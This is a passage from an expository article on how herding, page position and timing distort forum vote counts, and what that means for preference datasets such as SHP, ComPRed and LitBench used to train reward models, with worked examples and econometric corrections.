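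This comparison doesn't account for who opened each story. Among participants who clicked on anything, the average number of stories opened fell from 4.3 to 2.5 when counts were visible. Those who saw counts may have kept opening the stories that suited them and skipped the ones they were unsure about, which would raise the share of votes after a click without changing anyone's opinion.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor had an advantage here because they could follow the same users over time. In his summary of the study, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), Taylor reports that the added votes drew attention to comments and led more people to vote. The team found little sign that the added votes attracted a different type of voter. But the proportion of upvotes changed within groups of similar users, and Taylor concludes that changes of opinion were a significant part of the effect.

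The disagreement may come partly from differences between the tasks. People in MusicLab were choosing songs for themselves and had to click on a song before they could hear it. Forum readers see an answer and its public score together before they vote, which is closer to Muchnik's setting. Votes per reader on a forum could therefore still reflect herding, even if the platform published the number of readers.

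### Why an average effect cannot correct a label

The measured effects vary too much for any one of them to apply generally. An added upvote raised scores by 25% for comments on one site and by 11% for posts on Reddit, but did not clearly change the average score of Reddit comments. Muchnik's team found positive herding in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or "fun". Sites also change their designs, as Reddit did in 2014 when it removed its separate totals of upvotes and downvotes, a few months after Glenski and Weninger finished collecting data.

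Even an estimate from the right site would be of little use for judging a particular pair of texts, because the 11% increase is an average over very different outcomes. At least half of the posts in the experiment finished with 2 points or fewer, and the added votes made the most difference among posts with high scores. Suppose Reddit post A ended with 11 points and post B with 10, and a researcher somehow knows that A's first upvote was a fluke. Dividing A's score by 1.11 gives 9.9, which would reverse the label, but the fluke may have added nothing to A's score, or several points.

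In ordinary data, the researcher doesn't know which votes were arbitrary. Glenski and Weninger's software voted without reading, but a real first upvote usually comes from someone who liked the text. A real upvote like that is evidence of the text's appeal as well as a cause of later votes, so discounting every early vote would discard some of the preference the label is meant to record.

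## Comparing answers within one thread

Nobody can tell from a vote total which early votes were flukes, so developers who make labels from forum votes rarely try to correct the scores. Instead, they compare two replies to the same post, hoping that any distortion affects both scores equally.

Let T be the number of people who open a thread, s the share of them who see a given reply, and a the net votes per viewer of that reply. Each reply's score is then T × s × a, and for replies A and B in the same thread

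$$\frac{\text{score}_A}{\text{score}_B} = \frac{s_A}{s_B} \times \frac{a_A}{a_B}$$

Comparing two replies in the same thread cancels the thread's traffic, T. This matters because threads differ enormously in size. As Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, a fairly dull comment in a popular thread can get more votes than an interesting one in a quiet part of the site. The comparison also cancels the topic, because both replies answer the same post. It removes most of the difference in audience too, since we are no longer comparing beginners' votes on one reply with compiler experts' votes on another.

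Comparing two answers in the same thread doesn't remove the effect of s_A/s_B, the ratio of the shares of visitors who see each answer. If 80% of visitors see A and 20% see B, A will have the higher score unless B gets more than four times as many net votes per viewer. The comparison also doesn't remove herding or differences between early and late readers. For example, if regular members read a thread in its first hour and strangers from the front page read it the next day, a reply posted overnight gets votes only from the strangers.

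### Votes as a first course of training

At the AI company Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used within-thread pairs without any adjustment for exposure. From Reddit they took 1.1 million pairs of comment chains that differed only in the last comment, and marked the chain whose last comment had more upvotes as better. From Stack Exchange they took 5.8 million pairs of answers, after giving each answer the value

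$$\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})$$

rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked the question had accepted the answer. An answer with 10 upvotes gets a 3 and one with 20 gets a 4, so acceptance counts for about as much as a doubling of the votes. Answers with 12 and 20 upvotes both get a 4 and can't form a pair. The rounding thus removes many narrow wins, though not all of them, because 10 and 11 upvotes happen to fall on either side of a boundary.

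The team used these labels for an extra stage of training, not as a finished guide to what people want. They then trained the reward model on a much smaller set of purpose-made comparisons. In their largest model, the extra stage raised average accuracy across the tests when only 500 or 5,000 of those comparisons followed. The tests included choosing between summaries that paid workers had ranked.

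That is weaker support for vote labels than it sounds, because a third source of pairs also helped and contains no votes. It consists of 1.4 million Wikipedia passages before and after an editor reverted suspected vandalism. When Askell and colleagues trained on the pair labels alone, the model at first learned faster from the later comparisons but eventually did worse than it would have without this training. The gains became consistent only when they also trained the model to imitate the better text in each pair. They suspected that pair labels alone teach "trivial" features such as length and word frequency. Still, combining labels with imitation worked better than imitation alone, so the labels contributed something.

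### Replies posted close together

Pairing replies that appeared at about the same time can bring s_A/s_B nearer to 1. *Talking to the crowd* (2015) did this on Reddit by ranking sets of ten consecutive comments from a short stretch of a single thread. Gao and colleagues at Microsoft applied the idea on a much larger scale to train the DialogRPT models.

"Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data" paired Reddit comments that replied to the same text within an hour of each other, and required a minimum gap between their scores. A comment with more downvotes than upvotes could only be used as the lower-ranked comment in a pair. Of the 133 million training pairs, about 41 million compared votes. Others compared the number of direct replies or the length of the conversation that followed, and the rest compared human replies with random or machine-written ones.

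Comparing only comments posted within an hour of each other reduces the earlier comment's head start, but how much remains depends on the thread. An hour is a short time if people read the thread for a week. But if most readers come in the first three hours, a comment posted 50 minutes after its rival has missed a good part of the audience, and it may also start lower on the page.

The model trained on votes picked the higher-scoring comment in 68.3% of 5,000 held-out pairs, compared with 53.1% for guessing from length alone and 57.1% for averaging the typical scores of the words in each comment. Because visibility and social influence might still affect these pairs, Gao and colleagues also ran a test in which neither could. For each of 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies, five judges chose the reply they would rather send or receive. The models of votes and replies, combined, agreed with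 the judges 62.9% of the time, and adding a model that estimates how human a reply sounds raised agreement to 79.2%.

So Reddit feedback predicted only weakly what people chose when nobody could see a score. The team also used the judges' choices to set the weights of the three feedback models, and the fitted weights penalized replies likely to draw many direct responses. They did not report how well the human-likeness model did by itself, so it is hard to say how much the votes added to the 79.2%.

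### The timestamp rule

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) includes only pairs in which the later comment scored higher despite the earlier comment's head start, rather than correcting for that advantage.

Let e_L and e_E be the exposure of the later and the earlier reply, and a_L and a_E their net votes per viewer. If the later reply has the higher score, then on average

$$e_L \, a_L > e_E \, a_E \quad\text{and so}\quad \frac{a_L}{a_E} > \frac{e_E}{e_L}$$

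If the later reply also had no more viewers than the earlier one, the right-hand side is at least 1, and readers must like the later reply more. The researcher only needs to know which reply had more viewers. When the earlier reply has the higher score, its extra votes could come from extra viewers, so SHP leaves the pair out.

SHP contains 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), including r/askculinary, r/askengineers and r/legaladvice. These were chosen because they are large forums where people ask questions and value helpful answers. The dataset excludes edited posts, and comments by moderators or the person who asked the question. It includes at most 50 comments per post so that a few very large threads don't dominate.

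Stanford's documentation gives two contradictory versions of the rule. The introduction gives it as above, with the preferred comment written after the other. The list of selection criteria reverses the order, admitting a pair if the preferred comment "was written no later than" the other and has the higher score. A dataset built that way would consist of the comparisons that the head start distorts most. The introduction is correct, because the field seconds_difference records how many seconds after the less preferred comment the preferred one appeared, and the documentation gives its minimum as zero.

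Other datasets have adopted the rule. *SHP-2* extends it to 4.8 million pairs in 129 subject areas, with Stack Exchange as a second source. In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) used it to build ComPRed, a collection from 187 subreddits on science, finance, history, politics and gender. They give the reward model the subreddit's name so it can learn that r/Conservative and r/askliberal reward different answers to the same question. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) applied the rule to short stories from r/WritingPrompts, where people write fiction in response to premises posted by others.

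| Dataset | Pairs | Votes each reply needs | Gap between the scores | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 385,563 | Score of at least 2 | Any | At most 50 comments per post |
| ComPRed | 1,371,271 for training | No minimum given | Winner has at least double | At most 5 pairs per thread; neither reply has over 5 times as many sentences as the other |
| LitBench | 43,827 for training, 2,480 for testing | At least 10 upvotes | At least 25% of the winner's votes | Longer and shorter stories win equally often |

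*EnGRICH* (2026), which trains models to judge text with the help of human critiques, uses LitBench's labelled test pairs as one measure of human judgement.

### How the later reply can end up with more viewers

The rule depends on the later reply having had no more viewers than the earlier one. This holds if everyone who read the later reply also read the earlier one, as when a page lists replies in order of arrival and people read from the top. *The Guardian*'s comment threads are roughly like this. *Top Comment or Flop Comment?* (2020) reports that the votes on a comment there depend on its place in the chronological order. Votes don't move a late comment up the page, so the rule should work fairly well there.

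Reddit and Stack Exchange move replies up the page as they gain votes. Suppose 1,000 people see an earlier reply and it gets 6 net votes per 100 viewers, for a total of 60. A later reply gets only 3 per 100, but it reaches the top of the page before most readers arrive, so 5,000 people see it and it gets 150. The timestamp rule then labels the later reply as preferred, even though the earlier one got twice as many net votes per viewer.

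Early replies have an advantage on average. In *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation*, Ye, Grogan and colleagues (2024) studied 3.16 million comments on 96,123 Reddit posts about mental health. They simulated voters who arrive at a steady rate and vote at random for any comment already posted. Early comments got more votes in the simulation because they had been there longer, but their lead was bigger in the real data. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to early comments' higher places on the page. Voters who mostly arrive early would produce a similar pattern, but early comments had more exposure under either explanation.

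That supports the premise for comments in general, but the rule keeps only the later replies that won. On a page sorted by votes, those replies are the most likely to have spent time at the top. The advantage is also an average, with many exceptions. *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions* (2017) found that being early did not guarantee a high score on Reddit.

In March 2023, Hugging Face user rayhou told SHP's maintainers that Reddit collapses comments far down the page, so the top ones will probably get more votes (*Is sorting method considered during data collection?*). The maintainers agreed that a comment's score is a biased estimate of how much people like it. But they argued that "the direction of the collective preference is valid", because a later comment that ends up with a higher score must have overcome the bias at some point, even if it benefited from the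 same bias afterwards.

There is something to this. On a page sorted strictly by score, the later reply starts underneath and has to catch up while fewer people are looking at it, which a better reply is more likely to manage. The trouble is that catching up may take only one vote. Take the same two replies before anyone has voted on either. Reddit breaks ties in favour of the earlier comment, according to Ye and colleagues, so the better reply is on top. If the top place gets five times as much attention as the next, the chance that the first vote goes to the weaker, later reply is

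$$\frac{3}{3 + 5 \times 6} \approx 9\%$$

When that happens the weaker reply takes the top place and the fivefold attention with it. From then on it collects 15 votes for every 6 that go to the better reply, which is the ratio of 150 to 60 in the final scores. If the later reply had been the better one, with the two rates swapped, its chance of getting the first vote would have been 29%. An early overtaking is thus about three times as likely when the later reply deserves it. That is real evidence, but it is much thinner than a score of 150 to 60 suggests. (The lead can change hands again, which this sum ignores.)

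The maintainers' argument is even weaker under Reddit's "best" order, because a reply can rise above another before matching its score. A later reply with ten upvotes and one downvote can rank above an earlier one with forty upvotes and twenty downvotes, then make up the 11-point difference while in the higher position. It ranks higher because few of its voters disliked it, but most of its readers may have been too indifferent to vote.

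### What a wide margin buys

SHP's maintainers suggest training only on pairs in which the winner has more than twice the loser's score, and ComPRed's makers imposed a similar limit. This margin protects the label as long as the later reply had less than twice the earlier one's exposure. The maintainers' own reason is that a wide gap makes it less likely that random voting noise reversed the order.

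Neither kind of protection is complete. The reply that won by 150 to 60 has a ratio of 2.5 and passes. Herding and position bias also compound as votes accumulate, so some of the widest gaps will come from replies that drew most of the attention. Raising the threshold removes narrow wins that may be due to chance, but the remaining comparisons may contain a larger share won through attention.

The ratio between two scores means little when the scores are small. Reddit's scores start at 1, so if a later comment beats an earlier one by 4 to 2 and nobody downvoted either, the later comment has three upvotes and the earlier has one. If readers liked the two comments equally and both were equally visible, four votes would still split three to one in the later comment's favour a quarter of the time.

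*VPO* (2024) uses the raw scores in SHP to set how strongly the language model should prefer one comment to the other. The maintainers' timestamp argument doesn't justify this, because even when it works, it shows only which comment readers like better. Estimating how much better they like it requires the ratio of the two comments' exposures, which nobody recorded.

### The later reply always wins

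In these datasets, the preferred reply in each pair is always the later one. A model that could tell which reply came later would therefore get every label right without knowing anything about what readers like. In SHP, comments are randomly assigned to positions A and B, so a model can't use their order in the file, but their wording can still reveal the timing. A late reply is more likely to contain phrases such as "as others have said", to correct an earlier answer, or to add a minor point because someone has already made the main one.

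Length may be another such clue. Before Fein and colleagues adjusted their data, the longer story won in 65% of pairs. Readers of r/WritingPrompts may enjoy longer stories, but longer stories also take longer to write and so tend to arrive later. In a dataset where the later story always wins, they would win most pairs even if readers didn't care about length. The team removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often across the range of length differences. This removes length as a clue, but it also removes any real preference for length and leaves every other sign of lateness in place.

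To test whether their filters had helped, Fein and colleagues trained small reward models on versions of the data and scored each model on the LitBench test pairs. A model trained on pairs chosen without regard to timing levelled off at 65% accuracy, and a model trained with the timestamp rule but without the length adjustment reached 70%. The difference may partly reflect the test itself, because the test pairs also follow the timestamp rule. A model that had learned to recognise late stories would score higher on such a test. A model trained on ordinary pairs, in which early stories often win because they were early, might learn to favour signs of earliness and score lower. The two training sets also differed in size (395,000 pairs without the rule and 1.03 million with it), and Fein and colleagues mention the minimum of ten upvotes only for the smaller one.

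Developers could check for this leak by taking pairs of replies with equal scores, which the rule never uses, and seeing whether the reward model tends to give the later reply the higher reward. If it does so by a wide margin, it has partly learned to predict which reply was posted later.

Minimum scores exclude stories with too few votes to be informative, but they also cause a less obvious distortion, because votes depend on both appeal and exposure. A story that 1% of viewers upvote needs about 1,000 viewers to reach LitBench's minimum of ten votes, while a story that 10% upvote needs about 100. Among the stories that pass, the less appealing ones therefore tend to have been seen by more people, even if appeal and exposure were originally unrelated. A later story of modest appeal gets into the dataset mainly when many people have seen it, so its late arrival no longer implies low exposure.

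### Labels that are easy to predict

SHP's maintainers also defend the labels by citing how accurately models learn to predict them. A language model trained on SHP predicts the preferred comment in 72% to 73% of test pairs overall, and in 65% to 80% on individual subreddits. The Stanford team released two such models, called SteamSHP, trained on both SHP and Anthropic's helpfulness labels. The larger scores 72.8% on the test data and the smaller 72.0%. In their reply to rayhou, the maintainers added that models trained and tested on Anthropic's labels, which come from individual annotators, reach similar accuracy.

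High accuracy rules out the possibility that the labels are mostly random, but it can't establish that they record preferences. If a dataset always marked the longer of two comments as preferred, a model could reach 100% accuracy even though the labels didn't measure what anyone liked. The test pairs in SHP come from the same votes, page layout and timestamp rule as the training pairs, so a model can learn the rule's systematic errors from the training pairs and score higher on the test pairs by repeating them.

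*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reversed a share of the labels in several preference datasets and found that the resulting reward models performed nearly as well as before. A reward model can therefore test well even when its training labels contain many random errors. It can also test well when the errors are consistent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that if errors caused by annotators' changing condition consistently favour certain wording, a reward model may learn to reward that wording. Label errors also consistently favour phrases typical of late replies, but those errors have a different cause.

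The advice to train on wide margins has the same problem. On r/askculinary, a model trained only on pairs with a score ratio of two or more, and at most five pairs per post, did better on most test pairs than one trained on all the pairs. This result would be expected if the filter removes noise, but also if replies that win by a wide margin have a recognisable style. The test can't separate the two explanations, because votes decide which answer counts as right.

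SHP labels can be used both to train a model and, indirectly, to evaluate it. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains language models on SHP labels from four subreddits, then uses SteamSHP, whose own training included SHP labels, to measure how well they meet human preferences. A language model that had picked up the habits of late commenters could score well on this measure, and the procedure would not detect those habits.

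The ComPRed reward models, trained on vote pairs, reached 63% to 66% accuracy on other vote pairs, and knowing the subreddit added about a percentage point at most. Kumar and colleagues also used human annotators, but to compare replies written by language models rather than to check the labels. In 717 judgements, annotators favoured replies from the model trained with subreddit names 46.5% of the time and replies from the model trained without them 37.1% of the time. However, they were asked which reply would get more upvotes in the subreddit, not which they preferred, and many were new to the forum they were judging for.

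Fein and colleagues had two OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used a reward model trained on LitBench to pick the best and worst for each prompt. They asked 46 crowd workers in the United States and Britain to compare the two, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. The workers chose the reward model's top story 57% of the time and its bottom story 41% of the time. Because the stories were new, a head start, page position or visible score could not affect the result, and any ability the model had to recognize late posts should not have helped it much. The model had learned something from the vote labels about what readers enjoy, but only a modest amount, given that these were the stories it rated furthest apart out of 64 and that it had matched Reddit's votes in 78% of the test pairs.

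## Fixed effects and content that was posted more than once

Pairing replies within a thread doesn't correct for how many people saw each one. Researchers can correct for this by comparing how fast the same item collects votes at different positions on a page. If an article collects votes four times as fast at the top as lower down, and nothing else has changed, the difference comes from its position. Once researchers know how much each position affects voting, they can adjust every item's votes for it.

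The usual tool is a regression with fixed effects, which gives each item its own constant. For item i in time interval t,

$$\ln(\text{expected votes}_{it}) = q_i + p_r + b \times \text{age}_{it} + h_t$$

Here p_r is the effect of the item's current rank r, b is the effect of each hour of age, and h_t is the effect of the time of day. The constant q_i captures everything about the item that stays the same, such as its wording and topic. Researchers interpret q_i as the item's quality because it determines how many votes the item would get if all items had the same rank, age and time of day.

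In an invented example, article A gets 40 votes in ten minutes at rank 1, then 10 votes in ten minutes at rank 10. Ignoring the effects of age and hour, an article therefore gets four times as many votes at rank 1 as at rank 10. Article B appears only at rank 10, where it gets 20 votes in ten minutes. A label based on totals would favour A, by 50 votes to 20. But B got twice as many votes as A at rank 10, so its constant is higher (3.0 against 2.3), and the model predicts that it would get 80 votes in ten minutes at rank 1.

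This works only because A appeared at both ranks. Articles on real sites change rank, but slowly. In Stoddard's Reddit data, half of the observations were one place away from the article's position ten minutes earlier, and 83% were within five places. A comparison of rank 5 with rank 80 therefore has to combine many short moves. An article that moves that far has often aged several hours, so any error in the age term also distorts the estimated rank effects.

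### Quality estimates for Reddit and Hacker News

Stoddard fitted a model of this kind to votes recorded every ten minutes over about two weeks in 2014, on Hacker News and five subreddits. The model included a term for the displayed score to account for herding. Adding the time of day made the model overfit, so Stoddard used only weekday observations between 6 a.m. and 8 p.m. For Reddit, the model predicted the total of upvotes and downvotes, and Stoddard multiplied the result by the article's share of upvotes minus its share of downvotes.

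Nobody knows the true quality of a Reddit post, so Stoddard tested the method on MusicLab. The model used downloads from the eight worlds that sorted songs by popularity to predict downloads in the independent group. The predictions were too low, but by about the same factor for every song, so the estimates of the songs' relative quality were right. But this was an easier test than Reddit, where each post has only one history. Each song had eight, so bad luck in one world could offset good luck in another.

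On the real sites, the rank correlation between estimated quality and final score ran from 0.54 on r/worldnews to 0.80 on Hacker News. Stoddard found few mediocre articles among the most popular and concluded that popularity reflected quality better than expected. The correlations are probably too high, because the quality estimates and the scores come from the same votes, so a run of lucky votes raises both. The correlations also leave out articles that hardly anyone noticed. Of about 5,000 articles submitted to Hacker News during the study, only 1,500 reached the main ranking.

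The model also did not separate the effects of rank and score well. On r/news and r/pics, the full version implied that positions 200 to 300 got more views than the top 50. Stoddard dropped the score term for those two subreddits, so any herding there remains in the quality estimates.

### How a lucky vote distorts the estimate

Fixed effects remove whatever is constant about an item, but they don't remove luck, which varies over time and affects the item's later position on a ranked page. Suppose two equally good articles start in the middle of the page, where an article of that quality gets 10 votes in ten minutes on average. By chance, one gets 14 and the other gets 6. The site moves the first to the top, where twice as many people look, and the second to the bottom, where half as many do. From then on, each gets exactly the average number of votes for an article of its quality in its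 new position.

| Article | First ten minutes (middle) | Next ten minutes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky | 14 | 20 (top) | 34 |
| Unlucky | 6 | 5 (bottom) | 11 |

The lucky article has 3.1 times as many votes as its equal. Reaching the top position should have doubled its votes, but they rose by only 43% because its starting figure was inflated. The unlucky article's votes likewise fell by only 17% instead of half. A fixed-effects regression therefore underestimates the effect of position. It fits these four numbers perfectly by estimating that the lucky article is 14/6, or 2.3, times as good as the other. This is less distorted than the raw ratio of 3.1, but a preference label based on the article constants would still rate the lucky article above its equal.

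Economists call the broken assumption strict exogeneity. Write Y for the outcome (votes), X for the treatment (rank), A for the item's constant and U for luck, so that

$$Y_{it} = \beta X_{it} + A_i + U_{it}$$

Strict exogeneity requires

$$E[U_{it} \mid X_{i1}, \dots, X_{iT}, A_i] = 0$$

meaning that luck in any period is unrelated to the item's rank in every period, including later ones. Bonhomme (2025), in *Back to Feedback*, contrasts this with sequential exogeneity, under which luck must be unrelated to present and past ranks but may affect future ones. A site that sorts by votes violates strict exogeneity by design.

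Bonhomme shows that the resulting bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of periods, but doesn't shrink as the number of items grows. The best-known case is a regression of an outcome on its own previous value. If the true coefficient is 0.5, the estimate will be about 0.35 with ten periods and 0.43 with twenty. Those figures are for a simpler model than Stoddard's, but they suggest caution, since Stoddard included articles with as few as five observations.

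Videos with near-identical content give some idea of how strongly existing views can attract new ones. In *The Untold Story of the Clones*, Borghol, Ardon and colleagues (2013) collected 1,761 YouTube videos in 48 sets, with essentially the same pictures and sound within each set. They gave each set its own constant and compared each video's existing views with the views it gained over the next week. Among videos of similar age, one with twice as many views gained about twice as many new ones. This can't be due to differences in content. It could be due to differences between uploaders, although adding the uploader's number of followers to a model with views and age explained almost nothing more.

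Fixed effects also require that past treatments don't directly affect the current outcome (Imai and Kim, 2019, *When Should We Use Unit Fixed Effects Regression Models for Causal Inference*). This is doubtful for votes too, because an article that has spent an hour at the top has already reached many of the people who would have voted for it, and they can't vote again. Stoddard's age term accounts for the average loss of potential voters, but not for the larger loss among articles that more people have seen.

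### Repairs and their costs

Longer histories reduce the bias, but their length is limited. Stoddard discarded observations of articles more than 12 hours old, by which time over 95% of articles had received over 90% of the votes they would ever get. This leaves at most 72 ten-minute intervals per article. Extending the histories over days would mix in different readers and staler news.

The Arellano-Bond estimator, published in 1991, uses changes between periods instead of levels, which removes each item's constant. Luck in the earlier period partly caused the change in rank, so using that change directly would bias the estimate. The estimator therefore predicts the change from ranks the item held before that luck occurred, and uses only the predicted part. Bonhomme describes two common problems with this method. Earlier ranks may predict the change poorly, which makes the estimate erratic,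 and using many of them at once causes a different kind of instability. Subtraction also removes the constant that a researcher needs to measure quality, so the researcher has to estimate the rank effects first, then return to the votes to work out each item's quality.

The estimator also assumes that random shocks to an article's votes don't persist. If a breaking story makes an article topical for three hours, the story raises the article's votes now, its rank soon afterwards, and its votes at that new rank. Using earlier ranks doesn't solve this problem.

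Methods that allow feedback exist for vote counts but are harder to find for yes-or-no records of whether each reader voted. *Identification in a Binary Choice Panel Data Model with a Predetermined Covariate* (2023) describes the known results for such data as limited, and some of them are negative.

It is cleaner to estimate how each rank affects votes from other data, such as a shuffled list or a change in rank that votes did not cause. In the example, someone who knew that the top doubles votes and the bottom halves them would divide 34 by 3 and 11 by 1.5. The lucky article would still look 1.5 times as good as the other, but that difference is ordinary noise and shrinks as votes accumulate.

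### Links that failed the first time

Posting the same content again gives it a new score, a new position and different luck. In 2013 Eric Gilbert of Georgia Tech reported that 52% of popular Reddit links had gone unnoticed when first submitted. Olson (2015), in *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored*, points out that Gilbert studied only r/pics. Olson looked at every Reddit post from August 2014 and found that about 52% had a final score of 1 or less. The two figures match by coincidence, because Gilbert's covers only links that became popular, while Olson's covers all posts, including those with scores below 1, which at least one person saw and disliked.

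Gilbert's figure is good evidence that a score from a single posting can badly understate a link's appeal. It doesn't measure how likely Reddit is to overlook a good link, because Gilbert started from links that became popular and looked back, which leaves out good links that nobody reposted. A middling link may also succeed once by luck if it is posted enough times.

The later submitters may have written better titles. Gilbert, quoted in Nieman Lab's *On Reddit, good links rise to the top* (2013), notes that most resubmitted links had new titles, but that most of these reused more than half of the original's words. If titles explain much of the difference, they probably do so through subtle changes in wording.

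Lakkaraju, McAuley and Leskovec (2013), in *What's in a name?*, tried to isolate the effect of the title. They collected 132,307 Reddit submissions of 16,736 images, an average of 7.9 per image. They divided each score by the average for the same subreddit at the same time of day, then predicted the result for an image's nth posting with a formula that can be simplified to

$$\hat{A}_n = \beta + \phi \exp\left(-\sum_{i<n} \frac{\lambda_i A_i}{\Delta_i}\right)$$

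The constant β is the image's lasting appeal, and φ is a bonus for novelty. A_i is how well an earlier posting did, Δ_i is the number of days since that posting, and λ_i depends on which subreddit it appeared in. For example, if λ were 1 and an image did three times as well as average, a repost would get 5% of the novelty bonus after one day and 95% after sixty days.

The formula accounts for audiences remembering earlier posts. Average scores fell with each resubmission, and an image that had succeeded in a large subreddit rarely did well afterwards in a small one, whose members had probably seen it already. A developer who treated repeated posts as independent measurements of quality would therefore underrate content that succeeded early.

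Lakkaraju and colleagues attributed the difference between this prediction and the actual score to the title. The formula explained 53% of the variation in scores on a random set of held-out postings, and adding title features raised this to 62%. Title features alone explained only 8%. Without a constant for each image, a model might overestimate the effect of the word "kittens" in a title when people were voting for the kittens in the image.

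They also ran a live test with 85 images. They posted each one twice at about the same time, in different subreddits, once with a title that the model rated highly and once with a title that it rated poorly. The posts with highly rated titles received 10,959 points in total, and the others received 3,438. Two of the posts with highly rated titles reached Reddit's front page, and these may account for a large part of the difference. The totals don't show how many of the 85 images did better with the highly rated title.

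People also choose what to repost. Stoddard looked at 61,110 YouTube videos from 2012 submitted to r/videos. Those with more than a million YouTube views were submitted 3.6 times on average, compared with 1.5 times for all the videos. Studies of reposts therefore overrepresent content that many people like. The timing of reposts isn't random either. If people repost a link mainly after it flops, the next attempt will do better on average even if nothing about the link has improved, because the flop was partly bad luck. Economists had the same problem when evaluating job training, which people tend to enter after a dip in their earnings.

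### The same review on two books

Amazon readers could mark a review as helpful or unhelpful, and the site displayed how many people had voted and how many of them found it helpful. In *How Opinions are Received by Online Communities*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Kossinets and colleagues (2009) found 8,313 pairs of reviews with nearly the same text, meaning at least 70% of the sentences were near-duplicates, posted on different books. In one pair, the reviewer warned of a "skull splitting migraine headache" from a course of songs for learning Chinese, and again from the Korean version. The Chinese review was rated helpful by 26 of 30 voters, and the Korean one by 7 of 11.

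On average, the two copies were judged about equally helpful. But when one copy's star rating was much closer than the other's to its book's average rating, that copy was generally judged more helpful. Since the words were almost the same, this difference isolates the effect of context. The votes therefore don't measure the text alone, even when the number of voters is known.

However, the same text can be accurate about one product and inaccurate about another. A complaint may be fair to the Chinese course but unfair to the Korean one, and the courses' average ratings may reflect that difference. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues argue that the patterns in their data would not appear if readers were judging by product quality, but they had no separate measure of that quality. It is therefore safer to make preference labels by comparing reviews of the same book. Even then, part of a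 review's advantage may come from agreeing with the majority.

### Two tweets, one author, one link

*The effect of wording on message propagation* (Tan, Lee and Pang, 2014) uses the closest of these designs to a preference label. It pairs tweets in which the same person linked to the same page in different words, and labels the one with more retweets as better. This isolates the wording by holding the author and topic fixed. Twitter listed tweets in strict chronological order at the time, so early retweets couldn't raise a tweet's rank.

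Timing and audience could still affect retweet counts. Tan and colleagues checked this directly using 632,000 pairs of tweets in which the same author had posted the same words twice, differing only in spacing, so wording couldn't explain any gap in retweets. The gap was smallest when the two tweets appeared within 12 hours of each other and the author had more than 5,000 followers. The correlation between the two retweet counts was then 0.85, compared with 0.31 for the other identical pairs. The team applied both limits to the pairs with different wording.

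They then dropped the half of the pairs with the most similar wording and kept the 5% at each extreme of the difference in retweets, which left 11,404 pairs. The later tweet got more retweets in half of them, so a model could gain nothing by recognising which text came later, unlike in data built with the timestamp rule. In the pairs they kept, the later tweet had either at least 10 more retweets than the earlier one or at least 15 fewer. This asymmetry may mean that the earlier tweet still had a small advantage after filtering. Users may also have tweeted again because their first attempt did badly.

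When 106 people guessed which of two tweets by the same author on the same topic had spread further, they were right 61.3% of the time on average. A simple classifier trained on such pairs reached 65.6% on new pairs from other authors. A second classifier, trained on the 10,000 most retweeted and 10,000 least retweeted tweets in a large collection without matching authors or topics, also used the author's follower count and the time of posting. It separated popular from unpopular tweets with 98.8% accuracy but was right on only 55.3% of the new matched pairs, where guessing would get 50%.

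A reward model trained on unmatched vote totals could fail in the same way, by predicting popularity almost perfectly while learning very little about which of two wordings people respond to. The matched labels are also flawed, because retweets measure what people share, which may not be what they like. The words most reliably associated with more retweets included "please" and "retweet", so a language model trained on these labels might learn to ask for retweets.

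## Instrumental variables on Stack Exchange

Most forum answers appear only once, so researchers can't compare copies of them. They can instead look for an instrument, a variable that affects an answer's later votes only by shifting its early votes or position. The part of the early votes that comes from the instrument is then unrelated to the answer's quality.

Suppose a software fault hides half of all new answers, picked at random, for their first hour. Hidden answers end up with 2 early votes on average, and the others with 4. After that, hidden answers gain 9 more votes and the others gain 10. The fault changed early votes by 2 and later votes by 1, so each early vote brought in half a later vote. For an instrument Z that is either on or off, a cause X and an outcome Y, the estimate is

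$$\frac{E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]}{E[X \mid Z=1] - E[X \mid Z=0]}$$

Directly comparing answers that had many early votes with answers that had few would give a larger figure, because good answers attract votes both early and late.

Two-stage least squares computes the same estimate with two regressions, and it can handle several instruments and control variables. The first regression predicts early votes from the instrument, giving 2 for hidden answers and 4 for the others. The second predicts later votes from those predictions, and its slope is (10 − 9)/(4 − 2), or 0.5. Quality can't distort the slope because all hidden answers get the same prediction, however good they are.

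An instrument has to be related to the cause, affect the outcome only through that cause (the exclusion restriction), and share no causes with the outcome. Data can confirm only the first condition. In the example, random selection rules out shared causes, but exclusion could still fail. If some readers who missed a hidden answer came back and voted for it later, adding 0.5 votes to its later total, the true effect would be 0.75 instead of 0.5. A weak instrument makes this error much larger. If the fault had changed early votes by only 0.1, the same half vote would have changed the estimate by 5.

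Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, applied the method to a September 2017 archive of Stack Exchange. They chose three sites on different subjects: English (210,338 answers), Super User, which covers computing (529,214), and Math (1,160,697). They left out Stack Overflow because it was much larger. They studied herding, position bias and reputation bias, which is the effect of an answerer's standing on the votes for an answer. Stack Exchange shows this standing beside each answer as a points total and a count of gold, silver and bronze badges.

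### Badges and past questions

Able people write better answers and also collect more badges, so ability is a confounder. Dev and colleagues looked for something that raises a person's standing without improving their next answer. They chose the popularity of the questions the person had previously answered, because an answer on a busy page should earn more reputation than an equally good answer on a quiet one. They measured popularity by views, favourites, score, comments and number of answers, and controlled for the popularity of the current question. They rejected the number of past posts and the length of time the person had been posting, because practice may make people better at answering.

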